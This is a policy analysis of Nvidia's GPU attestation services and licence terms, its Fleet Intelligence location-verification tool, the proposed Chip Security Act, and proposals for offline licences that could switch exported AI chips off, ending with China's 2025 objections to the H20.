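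Trust Outpost keeps copies of both kinds of data inside the customer's network. It suits data centres that are cut off from the internet or must keep information in one country, and it lets customers set their own attestation policies. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says customers need "appropriate agreements with NVIDIA" to get it. Subscribers can download the software and its source code from Nvidia's catalogue, according to Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*.

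In the standard method, Intel's service checks the processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, so it doesn't provide a second opinion on the GPU. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even if the processor would have passed. Intel can instead check the GPU with a verifier that it runs itself, so that NRAS doesn't need to respond during the check. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells customers to install Nvidia's software library and use it for local or remote attestation.

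Someone could also write a new verifier. Nvidia's reference values are available at a public web address, as an IETF wiki page explains, and standard software can query the certificate-status service. However, in its general software licence, Nvidia (2026) forbids customers to use its software to develop competing products, or to replace its components with others that implement the same programming interfaces. A company selling an independent verifier would need to know whether Nvidia considered it a competitor.

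Running the verifier locally limits what Nvidia can do to a single customer. With NRAS, Nvidia could in principle return a false result for a good GPU. A local verifier reaches its own result from signed data, and the reference values are the same for everyone using a given driver and VBIOS. To make the same GPU fail, Nvidia would have to refuse the customer access to the data or revoke a certificate. The customer could show others the signed revocation but could not overturn it.

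### The licence and the API key

Nvidia (2026) allows free development with its confidential computing but requires a paid licence for commercial use. Its terms, last modified on 4 September, cover the attestation services, the driver and the programming tools. A cloud company must buy the licence before it offers a confidential computing product to customers. It must also keep usage records for at least three years after its subscription, and Nvidia may normally audit them once a year.

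Under one clause, a cloud company may not prevent customers who rent its GPUs from using Nvidia's attestation services directly. Customers therefore do not have to take the company's word that a GPU passed, and the company cannot make its own verifier the only one they may use.

API keys, codes that identify the account making a request, are a further condition. In an advisory notice, Nvidia announced that all three online services would require them from 15 August 2025, but it also said that requests without a key would merely be slower after that date. Nvidia's undated *Deployment Guide* calls keys "currently an optional step" and says they will be required for all production deployments. In June 2026 Intel still listed the key as optional for GPU checks. It warned that Nvidia might throttle requests without one and did not guarantee them any level of service.

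Mandatory keys would make it easier for Nvidia to deny service to selected customers. Nvidia's *Authentication Key Generation* states that a single key gives access to NRAS, the certificate-status service and the reference values. Nvidia could then shut a customer out of all three by disabling one account, without revoking a certificate or failing a GPU. A local verifier would also stop receiving fresh data, and could use stored data only until it became too old for the people relying on it.

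Cloud companies now largely decide how old their stored copies of Nvidia's attestation data can be. Nvidia's November 2025 terms required companies that stored this data for their customers to refresh it every 24 hours or label it stale. The September 2026 terms drop that rule and instead require companies to publish how often they update their copies, state that Nvidia may update the originals more often, and promptly tell customers about revocations. The change makes a short interruption in updates less disruptive, but customers may rely on a GPU for longer after Nvidia has revoked its certificate.

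Nvidia's current terms also allow it to collect IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each GPU, both to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting. Nvidia promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes. The terms include the GPU's "unique identity key pair" in this information, which is probably loose drafting, since the private key should never leave the chip. Even without the private key, Nvidia could build a record of which GPUs a customer checks and from where. Unlike Intel's group signatures for SGX, Nvidia's certificates reveal the individual chip to the verifier.

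### When Nvidia may cut off access

Users of Nvidia's free attestation services have almost no contractual protection. Nvidia (2025) limits these services, which are for research and development, to internal use outside production. They fall under its general cloud agreement, which lets Nvidia suspend or end a customer's use of a free service "at any time for any reason" (Nvidia, 2025).

Paying customers are better protected. Under the software licence, Nvidia must give written notice before terminating for a serious breach or a violation of the law. If the breach can be fixed, the customer has 30 days to fix it, or five if it has failed to pay. Nvidia may also suspend the software while a payment is overdue. After termination, the customer has to stop using the software and destroy all copies. A company could therefore lose permission to run a local verifier that still worked.

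Nvidia may also terminate when it reasonably judges that laws or regulations require it, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. The 30 days do not apply because there is no breach to correct. A US order similar to the one that led to Huawei losing its Android certification could therefore be enough. The customer could sue, but only in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

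Suing Nvidia might put a customer's service at risk. Nvidia's cloud agreement lets it terminate even a paid service if the customer takes part in legal proceedings against Nvidia about that service. It also lets Nvidia suspend a service before notifying the customer. It is not entirely clear whether these rules cover paid attestation. The September terms place confidential computing under the software licence, which contains neither rule, but Nvidia's *End-user License Agreement* for an attestation library names the cloud agreement as well. The software licence probably governs most paid use, because the September terms are more specific.

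Nvidia (2025) aims to keep its attestation service available to paying customers 99% of the time, which allows about seven hours of interruption in a 30-day month. Interruptions shorter than 15 minutes and suspensions permitted by the agreement do not count. The only compensation customers can claim for a longer failure is extra subscription time.

### Powers on paper and failures in practice

Although these powers are documented, neither Nvidia's published documents nor the accounts by Intel and by Gu and colleagues mention a case in which Nvidia singled out a customer and denied it attestation. Such a dispute could have stayed private, particularly if it concerned a contract. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to avoid one, since customers would hesitate to pay for confidential computing if they feared losing it.

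Honest customers have nevertheless seen genuine GPUs fail attestation. Nvidia's diagnostics can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, so the owner does not have to return them. The repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, and several older drivers did not recognise the new values. In an advisory, Nvidia said the failures did not indicate a security problem and told customers to install driver r550.127.05 or later. It suggested that they show the advisory to their security teams in the meantime.

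Nvidia caused this failure and could correct it with an update. An owner whose GPU kept failing for an unknown reason would be in a worse position. The troubleshooting guide advises users to report persistent problems on a public GitHub page, and in some cases to find a replacement system that passes. It describes no way to appeal to anyone outside Nvidia.

A GPU that fails attestation can still run in its ordinary mode, so the cloud company could rent it to customers who do not need confidential computing. The company would lose hospitals, AI developers and other customers who require the GPU to pass. Those customers choose to ask for attestation, whereas Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the US.

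## Location verification and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A GPU can pass Nvidia's attestation anywhere, but US export rules depend on where the chip is. Companies need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this requirement by buying the chips in other countries. According to the research group Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China. Location verification checks, after a sale, that a chip is still where its export licence allows.

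Somebody has to run these checks and decide when to report a missing chip. Nvidia is requiring foreign cloud companies to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, so it will help check on the buyers it earns money from.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a GPU because GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative, ping-based location verification, uses landmark servers in known places. Each server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The server measures how long the answer takes.

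Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

Suppose a cloud company has a licence to keep its GPUs in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds to that server puts the GPUs within 1,000 km of it, which rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore.

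| Round trip | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Kuala Lumpur? | Could it be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Yes | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes |

The chip that replies in 30 milliseconds may be in Hong Kong, but it may also be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow or indirect connection. Delay can only make a chip seem further away, so the server can send many pings and keep the fastest reply. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make a reply travel faster than light. Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air than light does through fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume that a 10-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,500 km away, which would still rule out Hong Kong.

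Adding more landmark servers narrows the area where the chip could be, because it has to be within range of all of them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimate the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so reaching that accuracy would take a server close to the data centre and a very direct connection. Much lower accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

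### Why the proof depends on the vendor's key

A fast reply shows only that some device near the server answered. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves an ordinary computer in its place. The computer can answer within a few milliseconds, but it cannot sign the answer, because the private key is inside the GPU. It could forward the message to Shenzhen for a signature, but that would add at least 25 milliseconds. A nonce in each message stops the smuggler from collecting signed answers in advance.

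Signing also takes time. If the chip needs 5 milliseconds to produce a signature, it will seem up to 500 km further away than it is, unless the verifier knows the usual signing time and subtracts it.

*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by ASF and the location-check seller GeoComply, lists two technologies that the method relies on: verification of the chip's identity and trusted servers. If either fails, the reported location can be false. The computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the answers itself if it had a copy of the GPU's key or a false key certified under Nvidia's root, and the GPU in Shenzhen would then appear never to have moved.

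Nvidia could also prevent an honest operator from proving a GPU's location by revoking the GPU's certificate. The chip would still answer within 5 milliseconds, but the verifier would no longer accept that the answer came from that chip. The landmark servers' operator could affect the result by recording a false delay or overlooking a chip that had stopped answering.

### What CSET recommends

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods of verifying chip location on four criteria: whether others can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating and how easily an inspector can repeat it. They favoured a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They considered pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, mail-in inspections and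 other kinds of geolocation. Pings also cost less than visiting every site, and the saving grows with the number of chips.

CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that proposed the idea in 2024, was more optimistic. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's system would also include inspections and central reporting, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other.

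The benefits would also be limited. CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, pings cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or reveal who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. A missing reply is suspicious only if someone knows that the chip exists and where it belongs. This is hard to track when a distributor sells a server to a cloud company, which later sells it to another. CSET therefore wants a single organisation to know every chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner, and to report chips that are elsewhere. The organisation could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security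 (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. IAPS similarly suggested combining pings with a central register of chips.

CSET separately recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for customers to monitor their own GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Customers could compare how their chips performed in different data centres, and the data could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

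Nvidia now offers the tool free to companies that own, operate or rent its data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent streams data about the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the machine's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

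The service also checks the GPUs' integrity once a day, or whenever the operator asks. The agent sends signed measurements from each GPU to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail, much as it does for confidential computing. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as a report.

A pass does not show where the GPU is. Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool describes a display that groups machines by the physical or cloud location where the operator enrolled them, but it does not explain how the service checks location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. To judge how precise the result is, an outsider would need to know how many landmark servers Nvidia uses and how close they are.

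Older chips are a bigger problem. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs, including the H100, as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it supports attestation only on the newer two. For an H100, it relies on what the agent reports. The agent runs on the operator's own computer and its code is public, so a dishonest operator could alter it to report that GPUs were still in the building after they had been removed.

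The hardware does not seem to be the obstacle. Nvidia's verifier already checks H100s for confidential computing, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that developers have demonstrated delay-based location verification on H100s.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia first attached a commercial advantage to Fleet Intelligence. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg.

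On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the US. The neoclouds will use the results for BIS audits. Nvidia said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but did not say what share of its chips that was. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

The announcement came two weeks after the Commerce Department introduced new rules on remote access. According to IANS, the department argued that a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the export controls by renting American chips in another country. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin. Nvidia said it would apply the rules worldwide and supported giving them a firmer basis in law.

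Fleet Intelligence can help enforce such a licence by showing whether a GPU has left Malaysia. It is much less useful against remote rental. A GPU in Malaysia answers a ping equally quickly whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, so someone still has to check the cloud company's customers.

The new rules also affect companies not suspected of smuggling. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval for GPUs. Many other sellers and cloud companies may also have little choice but to adopt it.

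Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement contains no start date, list of affected chips or penalty. It describes the tool as a new condition of buying, which suggests that Nvidia could turn down future orders. The company could also withhold partner status, as it reportedly does in Southeast Asia. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Nvidia would disable GPUs a customer already owns. The announcement also doesn't mention an appeal for a company that Nvidia wrongly considers non-compliant.

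### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. High-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

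The bill lets companies choose among methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, company attestations and pings. A company attestation here is the company's own statement about where its chips are, and need not involve a signature from the chip. Under the strictest option, the GPU would signal its location when it comes online.

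Nvidia had campaigned against a more intrusive idea, the kill switch. In August 2025, during a dispute with China about its H20 chip, the company wrote that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the act, told Reuters he had originally planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

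The Chip Security Act would not require chips to have kill switches or geofencing. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that lists both as examples of mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip and says the law may not be read as requiring them. CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but that overstates the clause, which only prevents regulators from using this law to demand one. The quoted words do not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or another law from requiring one. They also do not restrict what a vendor does outside the chip, such as refusing to sell to an operator that fails a location check.

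The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, but he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

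Foster supports the bill and is the only source for what Nvidia's representatives told him. But Nvidia's later decision to require location checks for neoclouds makes his account more believable. The industry could still reasonably object to the cost, or to a law that fixes technical requirements too early, but it would have a harder time arguing that the checks are infeasible when the largest manufacturer plans to make customers use them.

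In mid-November lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. At the end of the month House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China and other adversaries, but IANS does not report that he endorsed the act.

### The seller as inspector

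Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025, shortly after Cotton introduced his bill, Huang had said there was "no evidence" of this, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that documents show $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. US authorities are investigating the company. The committee also asked about Huang's relationship with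 a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not disclosed to Nvidia's board.

A location check could reveal this kind of discrepancy, whatever the investigation finds about Megaspeed. If a company imported 50,000 GPUs and only 30,000 answered pings from Malaysia, the verifier would have to ask about the other 20,000. They might be in storage, awaiting installation or out of order. Someone would have to decide how long to accept such explanations before informing BIS.

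Nvidia would have a financial interest in that decision. It is paid for a chip even if the buyer then smuggles it, and reporting a large customer could cost the company billions of dollars in future orders. Nvidia could protect those sales without falsifying a result, by treating missing chips as a technical fault and giving the customer another month.

Committee chairman Tim Scott asked in his opening statement whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years.

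Huang answered that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. In his view, the diversion happens after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer manufacturers, whose machines go to data centres and cloud companies. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the people who rent computing power from those companies, Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers" and called identifying them a real problem. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to see beyond Nvidia's immediate customers, but acknowledged that some customers or countries might not accept it.

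After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that the company complied with export laws and was strengthening its safeguards. The company has created a board committee on national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

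Nvidia does have reasons to take smuggling seriously. A scandal could lead Congress to restrict its exports much more tightly, and a company that knowingly helped a smuggler could face prosecution. Nvidia also knows its chips better than any outsider. But Huang told the senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news reports. The new compliance officer may improve Nvidia's oversight, but will still work for the company whose sales are at stake.

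In the consumer cases, critics mainly feared that a vendor would reject honest users or competing products. Nvidia could also benefit from accepting a customer it ought to report. It may have a motive to reject honest customers too, because some compete with its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. Neoclouds that have to install the agent will send Nvidia data on how busy their GPUs are, which a competitor would find useful.

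Supporters of the Chip Security Act are more willing to leave the checks to industry. CAIS Action Fund sees an advantage in having companies, not the government, prove where their chips are. Companies could choose on-site audits for data centres that are cut off from the internet and so cannot answer pings. The think tank CNAS (June 2025) likewise recommended that chip designers build the feature, so that an owner could prove a chip was not in China.

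CSET agrees that companies should choose their own methods at first, so that the industry can develop and test them. BIS could then require whichever worked best, or leave the choice open. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen after the trial period and whether the seller should ever run the servers.

| Power | Fleet Intelligence | CSET's recommended system |
|---|---|---|
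| Issuing device keys | Nvidia | Presumably the chip's designer |
| Approving software | Nvidia, for firmware and drivers | Presumably the chip's designer |
| Revoking keys | Nvidia | Presumably the chip's designer |
| Running the verifier | Nvidia | A third party certified by BIS |
| Setting the terms of access | Nvidia | BIS, if it makes the system compulsory |

A third-party verifier would have its own interests. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes NBC News as reporting that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act. Companies like these could gain business from compulsory checks. They would not lose chip sales by reporting a smuggler, but they might still be lenient if Nvidia chose and paid them. Certification by BIS would help, because BIS could replace a verifier that ignored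 missing chips. Under the EU's decision on Android, by contrast, Alphabet approves the bodies that certify its competitors.

BIS could also run the servers itself. That would remove the commercial conflict, but foreign governments might object to a US agency regularly contacting computers in their data centres. They might also object to Nvidia doing so on the agency's behalf.

An independent operator would still depend on the keys in the chips. It could measure the delay honestly, but it would need Nvidia's certificate to know which GPU had responded. Recording each chip's public key in a central register at export would partly solve this. The operator could then still recognise a chip whose certificate Nvidia later revoked, and could ask Nvidia to justify the revocation.

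An honest cloud company whose GPUs fail a location check could also defend itself by inviting an inspector to read the serial numbers. A GrapheneOS user has no such option, because showing someone the phone doesn't change Google's verdict. Inspecting thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, and the company would need a right to an inspection by someone other than Nvidia.

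## Licences that can switch AI chips off

If a smuggler disconnects a GPU from the internet, it stops responding to location checks but still works. Under offline licensing, even a disconnected chip would stop working after a limited time unless its owner got a new signed file, called a licence. This is separate from the export licence that a company needs to ship chips abroad.

Two American think tanks, CNAS and RAND, proposed licences that can switch AI chips off in January 2024. Three months later, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described how a manufacturer could add this licensing to existing chips with a firmware update.

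### How the allowance runs out

Petrie's design measures a chip's use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs each licence, which contains a number of cycles, the ID of one chip and a licence number. The chip needs no internet connection, because the operator can receive the licence by email and load it by hand.

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware. It also refuses any version older than a minimum stored in the chip, so the operator cannot go back to firmware without the licence check.
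2. It looks for a licence in its memory. The signature must match the regulator's public key, the ID must be the chip's own, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It works normally while the firmware subtracts each cycle from the allowance.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until the operator supplies one.

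Switching the chip off forfeits whatever remains of the current licence. Saving the count would require memory that the operator could not tamper with.

Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already had the security features such licences need, and estimated that a robust version of the licensing system would take about six months to develop. An attacker with expensive equipment might still defeat it on a few chips, but would struggle to do so on thousands. For chips already sold, a government could compel owners to install the licensing update, or offer easier approval of future purchases to those who did. A GPU that someone had bought outright could then need a regulator's permission to run.

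### Who signs what

The regulator signs the licences and the manufacturer signs the firmware. Petrie does not name a regulator, but advises against giving the job to chip manufacturers, who might avoid refusing customers for fear of bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver approved licences from their servers.

The manufacturer would keep more control than this division suggests, because its firmware contains the public key that determines whose licences the chip accepts. The manufacturer could sign a new version that contains a different public key or omits the licence check. Petrie warns that a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, or a dishonest employee, could make modified firmware look legitimate. The manufacturer could also release such firmware by choice or on a government's orders, though the operator would still have to install it.

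| Power | Petrie's 2024 design |
|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | The manufacturer |
| Approving software | The manufacturer, by signing firmware |
| Revoking keys | Presumably the manufacturer, but the regulator can stop a chip simply by not renewing its licence |
| Running the verifier | The chip checks each licence; the regulator decides who gets one |
| Setting the terms of access | The regulator |

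### A refused renewal

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 GPUs that run at 1.8 billion cycles a second. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which lasts

10^15 / (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 556,000 seconds,

or about 6.4 days. On Monday morning the company loads a licence into every GPU and stores one spare for each. On Wednesday morning the regulator announces that it will issue no more, because an inspector could not find some of the company's other GPUs. Each GPU has 4.4 days left on its current licence and 6.4 days on the spare, so the whole cluster stops in just under 11 days.

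The company cannot move licences from idle GPUs to busy ones, because each licence works on only one chip. Running the GPUs more slowly would make the licences last longer than 11 days, but the GPUs would not do much more work in total. A power cut would wipe out the rest of the current licence. The company's best option is probably to finish its most urgent jobs, save any half-trained models and move its customers to other chips.

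It can also ask the regulator to reconsider, but it will start losing customers unless the regulator reverses its decision within 11 days. Petrie leaves the licensing authority and its procedures to policymakers, so any right of appeal would have to come from the law. The manufacturer could not issue a replacement licence without the regulator's private key.

More spare licences would give the company more time, but would also let it carry on after regulators halted approvals in an emergency. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing new licences, a regulator could demand an attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

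The chip's memory may also force regulators to issue longer licences. Petrie proposes recording used licences in tiny fuses that a chip can burn only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that lasted about 18 days each. With longer licences, chips would keep running for longer after a regulator stopped renewing them.

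### What RAND and CNAS proposed

In the RAND working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues divided licensing into a meter, a licence and a throttle. The meter could measure energy use, arithmetic operations or data moved into memory, instead of clock cycles. The throttle could restrict only one function. For example, slowing the connections between chips would mainly hinder jobs that run across many chips, such as training a large model.

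In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warned that regulators could hinder legitimate business, hold back innovation or infringe on personal freedoms if they had too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them. The researchers called for privacy protections and rules on how outsiders may use the information.

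The same researchers suggested that manufacturers could use these mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by buying its gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI. Monitoring could help a company to "segment the market and restrict products to their intended uses". Nvidia could then use a feature introduced for public safety to make customers buy its more expensive data-centre chips, much as the printer companies in Anderson's example used authentication chips to sell cartridges. A milder commercial version already exists in Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have.

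CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would block a chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current licence where the rules required one. The licence would come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", which allows the arrangement that Petrie advised against. CNAS wanted licences for cases where an owner had obtained a chip in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check.

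In its summary, CNAS recommends checks that protect privacy, prizes for finding security flaws and common standards with allied countries. These would help against surveillance and hacking but would not help an owner whose licence the manufacturer had unfairly refused. CNAS also points out that governments could make manufacturers install the features now and decide later whether to use them. A later government could then switch on licensing that owners had not agreed to when they bought the chips.

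### Thousands of locks

Petrie has since revised the design to withstand physical attacks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each chip, each controlling some essential operation. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the number of transistors in an H100.

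Each block has the licensing authority's public key built permanently into its circuitry, so nobody could replace it later. This removes the manufacturer's power, under the earlier design, to change the key through a firmware update, but the key would also remain in place if the authority turned out to be untrustworthy. Buyers would still have to trust that the manufacturer had built in the right key. To check this, Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

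A block starts with no allowance every time the chip powers up. It generates a nonce and works only after the authority has signed a licence for that nonce. An operator could not rely on a store of spare licences, so a cluster that lost power would have to wait for the authority before restarting. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that there is time to repair a broken connection.

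Destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief who copied the keys could run any chip that accepted them. Petrie treats the choice of licensing authority as outside the paper's scope, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chips that lock themselves if someone tampers with them. In a later report, CNAS (2024) suggests that the US could reward manufacturers by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

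### Reporting and disabling

Some proposals separate oversight from enforcement. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists location checks and metering under oversight, and offline licensing under enforcement.

| Event | Chip that only reports | Chip that needs licences |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler disconnects it | It keeps working | It stops when its allowance runs out |
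| An honest operator wrongly fails a check | It keeps working while the operator objects | It stops unless the operator wins in time |
| The authority's servers fail for a month | The authority loses track of it | It stops unless the operator has enough spare licences |
| A thief steals the authority's signing key | The thief can forge approvals | The thief can keep smuggled chips running |

The case for licensing is that smugglers can ignore a failed report, but they would pay much less for a GPU that would stop working within two weeks. However, honest operators would face the same deadline after every mistake, and their customers could lose a service before the dispute was resolved.

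A reporting scheme can also start disabling chips without any change to the location check. A regulator could decide to renew licences only for chips that pass. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deactivating chips found in countries under export controls. An operator in Kuala Lumpur with a slow internet connection might then lose the use of its GPUs because the check could not rule out that they were in Hong Kong.

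As of early December 2026, American policy did not include licences that can switch AI chips off. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent cannot change a machine's settings, and the Chip Security Act would not require kill switches.

### China and the H20

The possibility of disabling chips had already become a diplomatic problem in 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on selling it.

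Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts who had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The statement named no particular flaw in the H20. According to Asia Times, Beijing wanted to know whether the US could locate the chips and turn them off.

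The summons could have led to a formal security review, though it was not itself a penalty. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to remove its chips.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The state newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, alleged that a hardware backdoor could allow a remote shutdown, according to SemiWiki's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. By 12 August the authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, particularly for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

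Fear of a kill switch was probably only one of the reasons. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had grown after senior US officials publicly dismissed it as an older chip and said selling it could hold back Huawei. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Nvidia's parking brake

Nvidia gave a longer answer in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in control would create a single point of failure for hackers to attack. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a customer's car.

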